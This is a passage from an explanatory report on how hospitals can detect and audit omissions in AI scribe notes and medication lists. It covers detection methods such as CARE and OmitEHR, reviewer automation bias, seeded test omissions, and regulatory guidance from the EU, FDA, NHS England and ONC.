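Rewording the instructions helped a little. The instructions for one judge, which the team's company uses in its own product, included a line stating that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line did not improve detection. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised detection from 13% to 26%, with false alarms unchanged at 12%. Using software to rewrite the prompts automatically produced no gain on new notes.

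Fox and colleagues give much the same explanation that Chen and colleagues gave for reviewers in general, which is that an omission leaves no text to examine. They also cite earlier work in which models spotted deletions much better when a marker showed where each one had been, but a hospital can't add such markers without already knowing what is missing.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

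Giving the model specific facts to look for worked better. In the team's main method, one model call lists the important facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation, without access to the note. A second call removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. The model then checks whether the note contains each fact, and the program flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

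The team also tried a single long prompt that tells the model to list the facts and check them in one call, with plenty of room to reason. The table compares both methods with the best judge that had no list of facts:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | What the reviewer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge without a list of facts | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Facts checked one by one, critical facts only | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact |
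| Facts listed and checked in a single call | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score |
| Facts checked one by one, less important facts included | 59.0% | 35.7% | The missing facts |

The single call finds more omissions than the strict fact-by-fact check and costs about 5 cents a note instead of 45. But it returns only a score, which gives a reviewer no specific items to accept or reject. The fact-by-fact check names the missing fact and quotes the transcript, and a second list must include both.

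Averaging the program's answers can hide an omission, because each note has about 38 facts and one missing fact barely changes the average. In a smaller test, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same rate of false alarms.

The judges' weakness was partly due to the settings and the model. All eight judges ran without reasoning, and letting one of them reason raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. The fact-by-fact check scored 0.79 on the same notes without reasoning. Even with an ordinary prompt, a Gemini model did better than the team's main model. At its most sensitive setting, it flagged 45% of the notes with an omission and 10% of the clean ones.

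Fox and colleagues treat a method as usable only if it flags at most 10% of clean notes. That limit makes sense for an automatic alarm, but a list that somebody will sort through can include more false suggestions, so the last row of the table is worth considering. If 300 of 1,000 notes have an omission, including less important facts would raise the number of flagged notes from about 93 to 427.

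The gain in omissions found is smaller than the rise from 24.6% to 59.0%. The program flags more than a third of notes that have nothing removed, so it must also flag many of the faulty notes for the wrong reason. If those false flags are equally common in both kinds of note, the program names the missing fact in about 36% of the faulty notes at the wider setting and about 23% at the strict one.

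Reviewers would therefore look at 334 more notes to find about 41 more omissions. At half a minute per note, they would find roughly 15 omissions an hour, compared with 3.6 an hour from reading the riskiest records in the invented hospital. The comparison is loose, because the documents differ and some notes would have several suggestions to check.

### Facts that appear twice in a note

Both methods fail when a note omits a fact from its main place but still mentions it elsewhere. For example, when a clinician finds a positive Murphy's sign, a pain response that suggests an inflamed gallbladder, it should be recorded in the examination section and may also appear in the assessment. If the scribe leaves it out of the examination section, the program still finds it in the assessment and marks it as present.

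The test set had 57 omissions of this kind. The strict fact-by-fact check flagged none of them, and the single call flagged four (7%), about as often as it flagged clean notes.

In 55 of the 61 examples the team built, the surviving mention of the fact was under a different heading. It is debatable whether these are omissions, since someone who reads the whole note will find the fact, but a doctor who opens only the allergy section will not see a penicillin allergy recorded in the history. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, so that the program looks for the allergy in the allergy section, but they have not tested this. A hospital could start with the few sections that people are most likely to read without the rest of the note, such as allergies and medications.

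### Real notes need their own cut-offs

The team also ran its methods on 261 notes from its census of AI scribes. The census had confirmed an omission in 87 of them and found no errors in the other 174.

| Method | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | Notes with no known error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Facts checked one by one, critical facts only | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single call | 85.1% | 44.2% |
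| Single call with a new cut-off | 32.2% | 5.2% |

Both methods flagged far more notes than in the main test, both with and without confirmed omissions. The test notes lacked at most one important fact by design, while real notes tend to be incomplete in several places. Some of the apparent false alarms are probably omissions that the census missed. The fact-by-fact check flagged 45 notes with a confirmed omission and named that omission in 34 of them, although the team matched the named omissions to the confirmed ones by shared wording, not by clinical review.

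With the original cut-off, the single call's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. A hospital can therefore predict little about the length of its second list from a vendor's published detection rate.

### How CARE decides what to show

CARE, the system that Bedi and colleagues built, sets its cut-offs using a sample of documents like the ones it will check. It works on sentences from the source instead of a list of facts:

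1. A model rates each source sentence five times for importance, giving 1 for essential, 0.5 for relevant and 0 for neither. CARE averages the five ratings.
2. The model rates in the same way how far the summary leaves the sentence out, from 0 (fully covered) to 1 (absent).
3. CARE highlights the sentence for the reviewer if both averages reach their thresholds.

In one consultation about breathlessness, the thresholds were 0.15 for importance and 0.05 for absence. Four of the 38 turns in the conversation show how the two scores work together:

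| What was said | Importance | Absence from summary | Highlighted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor prescribes two heart drugs | 1.00 | 0.00 | No |
| Patient describes struggling to breathe during tennis | 1.00 | 0.50 | Yes, though the summary covers it |
| Doctor notes there are no vision problems after cataract surgery | 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes, an omission |
| Patient says "okay. perfect." | 0.00 | 1.00 | No |

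CARE highlighted six turns, including both omissions in the conversation. Neither omission was alarming. One was the doctor's reassurance about the cataract surgery and a skin cancer removal.

To choose the thresholds, the team needed documents whose omissions were known. GPT-5 labelled the omissions with the help of a human-written summary. For any pair of thresholds, the team could then calculate the share of each document's omissions that CARE would fail to highlight, and average that share over the documents.

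CARE tests 441 pairs in a fixed order, from those that highlight nearly everything to those that highlight very little. For each pair, a statistical test checks whether the average share missed is convincingly below a limit, which was 15% in the main experiments. CARE stops at the first pair that fails, then uses the earlier pair that highlights the fewest sentences.

The importance and absence thresholds have to be set together because a sentence can fall below either one. When the team set the importance threshold first and then added the absence threshold, the average share missed rose to between 19% and 50%, depending on the type of document.

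Calibration needs at least 19 documents. With n documents, the smallest possible p-value is 0.85^n, reached when CARE misses nothing, and this first drops below 0.05 at n = 19. Calibrating on more documents shortens the list of highlighted sentences. For clinic conversations, CARE highlighted 34 sentences per conversation after calibration on 25 documents and about 17 after calibration on 75.

### What CARE's guarantee covers

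If the hospital's documents resemble the calibration sample, CARE leaves no more than 15% of omissions unhighlighted on average, with 95% confidence. The average is over documents, and a document with no omissions counts as zero. A set of mostly complete summaries can therefore meet the limit even if CARE misses many of the omissions in the few incomplete ones.

The guarantee doesn't apply to each document separately, and long documents usually still have an omission that CARE doesn't highlight:

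| Source | Sentences | Labelled as omissions | Highlighted | Documents with an omission not highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic conversations | 52 | 6 | 15 (29%) | 12% |
| Hospital notes | 115 | 56 | 71 (62%) | 63% |
| Long discharge records | 359 | 219 | 236 (66%) | 94% |

A reviewer who has to read two-thirds of a discharge record might as well read all of it. The workload is this high mainly because GPT-5 labelled 219 of the 359 sentences as important and missing. The summaries averaged only about 36 sentences, too few to include each of these separately. About a fifth of the sentences in these records repeat earlier ones, and many others probably elaborate on the same few events. Grouping sentences by event or defining more strictly what a summary should contain would give reviewers less to read.

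The guarantee also depends on GPT-5's labels. When two clinicians labelled 15 of the clinic conversations, CARE had missed 6.7% of the omissions according to one clinician's labels and 21.0% according to the other's. All omissions count equally, so a missed allergy counts the same as a missed remark about eyesight. The guarantee covers only what CARE highlights, not whether the reviewer acts on it.

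### What clinicians did with CARE's suggestions

Bedi and colleagues tested this with three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, who completed 75 reviews. The screen showed CARE's highlights in 37 of the reviews, chosen at random, and not in the other 38. The clinicians marked source sentences they considered important but missing from the summary, and edited the summary.

Clinicians marked 50.4% of the omissions without CARE and 60.3% with it, a gain of about 10 percentage points that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The headline figure with CARE was 79.0%, but it also counts omissions that CARE highlighted and the clinician did not mark. Reviews took just over 11 minutes with or without CARE.

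When GPT-5 relabelled 70 of the edited summaries, the omission rate was about 12 percentage points lower than before editing, with or without CARE. CARE put more omissions on clinicians' screens, but there is no evidence that they added more of the missing information to the summaries.

One likely reason is that only 17.7% of the highlights matched one of the study's labelled omissions. The clinicians' own marks did no better, at 15.2%, so the labels may have been too narrow. Differences between clinicians were also far larger than any effect of the software. Without CARE, one clinician marked 20% of the omissions and another marked 70%.

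The study used an earlier version of CARE, whose highlights may have been less accurate than those of the current version. The study is a useful early trial of the idea, but the 79.0% figure is closer to what clinicians could achieve by accepting every correct suggestion than to what they did achieve.

### Learning from past summaries what matters

Lin and colleagues based OmitEHR's measure of importance on what clinicians had included in past summaries. They collected 5,000 hospital admissions, each with a clinician's summary. An LLM labelled every sentence in the source notes by whether the summary reflected it, and the team trained a small model to predict those labels.

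For a new admission, the small model ranks all the sentences in the record by how likely a clinician is to include their content. An LLM then checks whether the AI-written summary covers the top 100, and the highest-ranked sentences it doesn't cover become suggestions. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents. The LLM check costs little more for longer records because it always covers 100 sentences.

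The 250 suggestions that two clinicians judged in the review described earlier, ten for each of 25 summaries, came from OmitEHR. The clinicians also judged 250 from a comparison system that used an LLM to rate importance, without knowing which system had produced which:

| Suggestions out of 250 | OmitEHR | LLM judges importance |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (56.4%) | 83 (33.2%) |
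| Confirmed by both | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |

The two systems' top-ranked suggestions were about equally good, and OmitEHR's advantage came from its lower-ranked ones. In 24 of the 25 summaries, OmitEHR found at least one omission that both clinicians confirmed, while the comparison system did so in 12.

Clinicians usually rejected OmitEHR's suggestions because they considered them unimportant. Of the 179 suggestions that at least one clinician rejected, clinicians judged 146 unimportant and 66 already covered by the summary. Better judgement of importance would therefore shorten the list of suggested items more than better checking of coverage would.

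The clinicians saw a short AI-written explanation of the context with each suggestion, which may have made some suggestions more persuasive. The study also had no decoys, such as sentences the summary already covered, to test how readily the clinicians would agree. But they rejected most of the comparison system's suggestions under the same conditions, so they were not approving everything they saw.

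These percentages measure the precision of the suggestions, not their recall. Nobody read the full records, which averaged about 580 sentences, to count the omissions that OmitEHR didn't suggest, and there may be many. In a separate test on 750 admissions, the 100 top-ranked sentences included only about half of the sentences reflected in the clinicians' summaries. OmitEHR never checks sentences outside the top 100.

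A model that learns from past summaries also learns to repeat their gaps. If a hospital's doctors seldom mention why they stopped a drug, the model will learn to treat the reason as unimportant. A fixed rule for high-risk items, such as always listing any anticoagulant that the summary doesn't mention, would catch some of these omissions.

### When reviewers trust the second list too much

A reviewer who has worked through two lists has even more reason to feel finished than after one. The reviewer may also trust the second list more, because its stated purpose is to show what is missing. Mammogram readers became worse at finding cancers that the software left unmarked, and reviewers could similarly become worse at finding omissions that appear on neither list.

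A rough calculation from the CARE study shows no sign that the highlights made clinicians search less. CARE highlighted 56.7% of the omissions and missed the other 43.3%. Clinicians using CARE caught about 51% of the omissions it missed, or 22.3% of all omissions. Clinicians working without CARE caught 50.4% of all omissions. However, the omissions CARE missed may have been easier or harder for people to spot than the rest.

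The clinicians marked about 67% of the omissions that CARE did highlight, which is 38.0% of the total. They may have disagreed with the other third, or seen no need to mark a sentence that was already highlighted. These figures show how much a drop in searching would matter:

- total caught = share highlighted × share of those accepted + share not highlighted × catch rate on those

With CARE, clinicians caught about 60% of omissions overall (0.567 × 0.67 + 0.433 × 0.51). If they had caught fewer than about 29% of the omissions CARE missed, they would have done worse with the highlights than without them.

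A fall that large is possible in ordinary work. The three clinicians had explicit instructions to look for missing content, and as co-authors of the study they had good reason to know that CARE was fallible. A doctor with a queue of discharge summaries may check the suggestions and look no further. It would be sensible for reviewers to search the riskiest parts of the record before they see the second list, although nobody seems to have tested that order with suggested omissions.

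Reviewers may also develop the opposite habit of dismissing suggestions too quickly. If five out of six suggestions are wrong, as they were according to the labels in the CARE study, the second list resembles the older mammography software with its many false marks. The reviewer then has to switch between a main list that is almost entirely right and a second list that is mostly wrong. Showing the ten strongest suggestions first, as in the OmitEHR study, would help, provided the screen makes clear that there may be others.

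### When both programs miss the same thing

A second pass adds little if it misses the same items as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), that analysis covered more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

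Most of those questions were multiple choice, so the figure doesn't show how often two models would leave out the same fact. But in the study by Figalová and colleagues, two runs of ChatGPT on the research abstracts missed largely the same records, which suggests that omissions can also overlap heavily.

Suppose the invented medication tool misses 200 of 1,000 changes, and a second program finds 80% of the 1,000 when it runs alone. If the two programs' errors were unrelated, the second would find 160 of the 200 missed changes. If it missed 60% of those 200, it would find only 80, with the same overall recall. A vendor that quotes only the second program's overall recall hasn't told the hospital what share of the first tool's misses it would find.

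Shared errors can also make a system look better than it is. CARE used GPT-5 to label the omissions and GPT-5-mini to look for them. If both models miss the same kind of fact, its absence never counts as an omission, so the measured miss rate stays low. Bedi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest calibrating on clinicians' labels instead.

A model from another developer should reduce the overlap in mistakes, and a different method may reduce it more. The two methods that Fox and colleagues tested ran on similar models and followed the same basic procedure. The single call flagged a faulty note from 77 of the 112 consultations, and adding the fact-by-fact check raised that to only 84. For medications, a simple program that searches the record for drug names and reports any missing from the list would also make many mistakes, but for different reasons from an LLM. It would miss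 a misspelled drug name that an LLM would recognise, but it would find a correctly spelled one on page 150 that an LLM might overlook.

In their census, Fox and colleagues conclude that finding omissions remains mainly a human reviewer's job. A second pass that reads the same source as the first cannot find some omissions, such as the answer about allergies that was missing from one recording.

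## Testing and governing the review once it is in use

If finding omissions remains mainly a human job, a hospital needs to know how often its reviewers succeed. It can measure this by giving them some lists from which a tester has removed known items, and counting how many they put back. Ordinary review can't supply this figure, because nobody learns about an omission that both the tool and the reviewer missed.

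### Choosing what to remove

The test needs records that somebody has already read in full, so that the hospital knows what each complete list contains. The tester removes a correct entry from some of the lists, leaves the others complete, and mixes them together. The complete lists show how often reviewers add entries that don't belong.

The removed items should resemble the tool's real omissions in type, severity and place in the record. If the tool mostly misses changes in written notes, removing entries that also appear in a medication table would make the test too easy. The tester also has to remove other traces of the item from the draft, such as a mention of "five medication changes" above a list that now has four.

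Real omissions make even better test items. When the full reading turns up changes that the tool missed, the hospital can give the tool's original list to a reviewer who hasn't seen that record. But real omissions are scarce, and 100 of the invented hospital's records would contain only about 20.

Suppose reviewers find 24 of 40 seeded omissions. The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 45% to 74%. The effect on the finished list is:

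- recall after review = tool's recall + (1 − tool's recall) × catch rate

If the tool has 80% recall and reviewers catch 60% of its omissions, recall after review is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 92%, or between 89% and 95% given the interval for the catch rate. If the seeded omissions were easier to spot than real ones and reviewers catch only 40% of the real ones, recall after review is 88%. The tool's own recall is also an estimate, and the range from the pharmacist's 100-record sample goes as low as 71%. With a tool recall of 71% and a 60% catch rate, recall after review would also be 88%.

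Forty seeded omissions are too few to measure individual reviewers accurately. Someone who finds five of eight could have a true catch rate anywhere from 31% to 86% (95% confidence interval), so the results are useful for judging the workflow but not for ranking staff.

### Keeping the test out of patients' care

Seeded omissions are safest in copies of closed records, where a mistake can't affect treatment. But reviewers who know they are being tested may search harder than usual, so the copies should look like ordinary work.

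Evans and colleagues managed this with the old mammograms they added to a breast screening service. They gave each case a fictitious name, date of birth and requisition number, and kept it out of official reports. A radiologist learned that a case was a test only when trying to enter an abnormal final report. None of the radiologists reported recognising an inserted case, although all had agreed in writing to take part in a study. The team found the process laborious but suggested that hospitals could use it for routine quality checks.

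Disguising a test would be harder on a ward. A pharmacist with a question about an invented patient might call the nurses, and an order placed for that patient might reach the pharmacy. The software would have to intercept those orders, and a few senior staff would need to know which patients were invented.

Removing an entry from a real patient's draft would make the test more realistic, but it is hard to justify because the omission could harm the patient if the reviewer missed it and the software then failed to restore the entry.

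Someone should keep a register of every test record and confirm afterwards that the number removed matches the number inserted. The records also have to come out of the hospital's statistics and any data it uses for research or to train models. Reviewers should then see what they missed.

### Whether test items keep reviewers alert

Airports test security staff in a similar way. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. These images measure performance, and they might also keep screeners alert by making targets less rare and providing feedback.

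Wolfe's laboratory experiments give this some support, since brief practice with frequent targets and full feedback seemed to help people. But occasional test items may help much less. Evans and colleagues inserted enough cases to roughly triple the share of mammograms showing cancer, and the radiologists still missed 30% of the inserted cancers. The study had no comparison group without inserted cases, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

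The effect should also depend on the tool's recall. If recall is 99%, about 1% of the invented hospital's records have an omission, and adding 40 test records raises that to nearly 5%. If recall is 80%, the share rises only from about 20% to 23%, which reviewers would hardly notice. Where the tests do help, the measured catch rate applies only while the tests continue.

### Which routine figures to watch

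The AI scribe company Abridge told KFF Health News, in a statement carried by HealthDay, that it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and written comments after releasing a model, and tests new versions against old ones. Ratings can be high even when reviewers miss omissions, as in the messaging study by Biro and colleagues, and a reviewer who stops searching for missing content makes fewer edits. The acceptance rate, the share of entries that reviewers leave unchanged, covers only what the tool listed.

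Time saved is also ambiguous, because some of it could come from quicker checking, which is a benefit only if the checking remains adequate. HealthDay mentions a study of five hospitals in which the doctors who used AI scribes most saved more than half an hour a day. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, the physician Rebecca Andrews warns that employers who expect greater efficiency may add work and leave clinicians less time for review.

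The number of items that reviewers add is more informative, provided the hospital also knows the catch rate. Dividing additions by the catch rate gives an estimate of how many items the tool omitted:

| Situation | Additions per 1,000 records | Catch rate on seeds | Estimated omissions by the tool | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 120 | 60% | 200 | 80 |
| The tool has improved | 60 | 60% | 100 | 40 |
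| Reviewers search less | 60 | 30% | 200 | 140 |

The last two rows have the same additions, but patients are safer than before in one and at greater risk in the other.

Omissions also come to light later, for example when a family doctor asks why a patient is taking two anticoagulants. The hospital needs a simple way to get reports of these omissions to the people running the review. The reports are too few and arrive too late to measure recall, and their number depends on how willing people are to report. But they show which omissions reach patients and what harm those omissions do.

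The most direct check is for a second person to read a random sample of reviewed records without seeing the tool's list or the first reviewer's additions. If 100 records contain 100 medication changes and the finished lists include 92 of them, recall after review is 92%, with a confidence interval of about 85% to 96%. This check doesn't depend on how realistic the seeds are, although the second reader will miss some items too.

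A repeat reading is possible only if the source still exists. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows an organisation to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. A hospital that deletes everything at sign-off can no longer find out what its scribe left out. It could keep a random sample for a limited period. It would then have to adapt the suggested wording for patients, which promises deletion once the clinician has checked the notes.

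### When reviewed lists become the answer key

A hospital with thousands of reviewed lists may want to use them to test the next version of its tool. Any omission that got through the review then counts as correct. For the invented tool, which finds 800 of 1,000 changes, the result depends on how the hospital made the key:

| How the hospital made the key | Changes in the key | Tool's apparent recall |
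|---|---|---|
| Reviewers checked the entries only | 800 | 100% |
| Reviewers also found 60% of the omissions | 920 | 87% |
| Independent readers found everything | 1,000 | 80% |

A better tool may even score lower. If it finds 50 of the 80 changes that the second key omits, the test will count those 50 correct entries as errors, and the developer may adjust the tool to leave them out.

Training a new model on reviewed lists can do more lasting damage. If the developer treats every passage without an accepted entry as containing nothing to list, the new model learns to ignore the kinds of passage that the old one missed. Reviewers then see items from such passages on the tool's lists even less often, and may become less likely to think of them.

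Omissions can also spread through the patient's record. If a discharge summary does not mention that the ward stopped warfarin, the family doctor may keep it on the patient's medication list. At the next admission, a tool reading that list will report warfarin as a current drug, and a reviewer who checks the tool's report against the list will find that they match.

To limit this, the hospital can set aside independently read records and never use them for training. It can label passages that nobody has read as "unchecked" instead of "nothing found". It can also mark text that a tool drafted, so that developers can exclude it or treat it with caution.

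### When to change the workflow

The lowest acceptable catch rate depends on the tool's recall. If the hospital wants the finished lists to include at least 90% of changes, reviewers must catch at least half of the omissions from a tool with 80% recall, and at least two-thirds from a tool with 70% recall.

The results of small tests vary by chance, so the hospital should decide in advance which result will trigger action. For a review that normally catches 60% of seeded omissions, it might act whenever reviewers find 18 or fewer out of 40. A result that low would occur about 4% of the time if the catch rate were still 60%, and about 80% of the time if it had fallen to 40%. The hospital could then repeat the test promptly and, in the meantime, have someone read the riskiest records without seeing the tool's list. It should also look for a cause, such as a heavier workload or omissions becoming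 rarer.

Before an update goes live, the hospital can run both versions on the records it has set aside. Comparing total recall is not enough, because a new version with the same recall may leave out different items, and the hospital would then have to change its checklist and seeds. Running a few fixed records every week can reveal an update that the vendor didn't announce, though some tools' output varies slightly between runs even without an update.

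Performance can also fall when the same software is used with different patients. In the earlier example, the tool found every medication change in the medication table but missed 200 of the 250 that appeared only in written notes. On a ward where half of the medication changes appear only in notes, the same tool's recall would be 60% instead of 80%. If reviewers still caught 60% of its omissions, recall after review would fall from 92% to 84%.

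For scribes, the relevant changes may be in how patients speak or where consultations take place. According to TechTarget, the 11 scribes in the comparison were less consistent than clinicians when there was background noise, when people wore masks, and when speakers were not native English speakers. A clinic that starts seeing many more such patients should measure omissions for them separately, because an overall average could hide the problem.

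### What a signature can honestly mean

NHS England suggests ending a letter with a statement that it was written with the help of a scribe and "has been reviewed by the health or care professional who takes responsibility". The reader learns who is responsible, but not whether that person compared the letter with anything.

A signature can reasonably attest to what the signer did. It can't attest that nothing is missing, for the reason Chen and colleagues gave, unless the signer has exhaustively checked the source. More specific wording would make the difference clear:

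| Wording | What the signer did | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Reviewed" | Unclear | Unclear |
| "Entries checked against the record" | Looked up every entry | Any number of omissions |
| "Drug chart and ward notes searched; scanned letters not read" | Looked for missing items in the named documents | Items overlooked there, and anything in the letters |

If "reviewed" were split into two separate statements, "entries checked" and "source searched", the next clinician would know how far to rely on the document, and managers could see how often reviewers search the source. As with "none found" fields, the software should not fill in either statement by default.

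Staff may be reluctant to sign a document stating that nobody searched for omissions, or may tick both boxes out of habit. Nobody seems to have tested whether separate statements improve the search. A hospital could test this by comparing catch rates before and after introducing them. If records marked "source searched" have no higher catch rate than the others, the statement is little evidence of a careful search.

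### What laws and official guidance cover

The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the EU AI Act's requirements for human oversight of high-risk systems. Providers must enable overseers to understand a system's limitations, watch for malfunctions and override its output. They must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as relying too much on a system's output. Omissions could fall under "limitations", but the article doesn't mention them or the danger of assuming that something is absent because the system didn't report it.

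The article's strictest rule applies to certain systems that identify people from biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. The rule protects people whom the system wrongly identifies, but it doesn't require anyone to look for people the system failed to recognise.

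Non-binding guidance from the FDA (2026), which regulates medical devices in the United States, recognises that automation bias can lead a clinician either to follow incorrect advice or to commit an error of omission, "failing to act because of not being prompted to do so". The guidance sets out which decision-support programs are not regulated as devices. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation.

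That condition mainly helps with verification, because a doctor can examine the software's reasons for recommending a drug but gets no reasons for one it left out. The FDA also advises developers to show clinicians when input data are missing or corrupted, which could reveal omissions caused by documents the tool didn't receive.

Programs that analyse medical images remain devices. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends how manufacturers should assess software that marks places on radiology images, and discusses sources of bias in studies of readers. A reader study that uses images with known cancers counts the cancers that both the software and the reader miss. But readers can get worse at finding unmarked cancers while overall sensitivity stays the same, as happened in the British CAD trial. A buyer should therefore ask for separate results on the cancers that the software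 missed.

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* addresses omissions most explicitly. It lists missing critical information among the clinical hazards and tells buyers to ask suppliers for evidence on omissions as well as errors. It also calls for ongoing audits, with monitoring data that the organisation collects and analyses independently of the manufacturer. Users must review and approve each output, but the guidance gives them no method for finding what is missing.

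NHS England's separate information governance guidance discusses omissions less. It requires users to check every note while there is still time for a meaningful review, but is mostly about inaccurate information. It also tells organisations to review a tool's "statistical accuracy", defined as how often its output is correct. Like precision, that figure could be high even for a tool that leaves out a lot.

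Official and outside accounts differ on whether scribes that write summaries are medical devices. NHS England's adoption guidance says generative AI summaries would probably qualify, but Fox and colleagues report that they don't, because a clinician is expected to review them. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* confirms that products intended to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions are devices. If other products are exempt because clinicians review their output, the number of omissions clinicians catch matters a great deal.

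American requirements for electronic record systems are about to loosen. In December 2025 the health department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on 28 October and mostly takes effect on 28 December or 1 January. It removes only 14 criteria, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026), but it keeps much of what had worried safety researchers in the proposal.

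Developers will have to attest to safety-enhanced design but will no longer have to test their designs on users and report the results. They also no longer have to provide background information about decision-support tools or meet the risk-management requirements for predictive ones. One of ONC's reasons was that few clinicians used the background information. None of these requirements appears to have dealt specifically with omissions, although user tests could have shown whether clinicians notice a missing item.

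Another change is more directly relevant to omissions. Certified software will no longer have to display data from two sources at the same time when clinicians reconcile patient information. The pharmacist in the earlier example found the missing warfarin by comparing two lists side by side.

Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) predicts that many of the capabilities removed from the certification requirements will depend on contracts instead, and advises healthcare providers to review their contracts. A hospital could use its contract to require side-by-side lists, recall figures for each type of item, notice of updates, access to sources for audits, and a safe way to insert test records.
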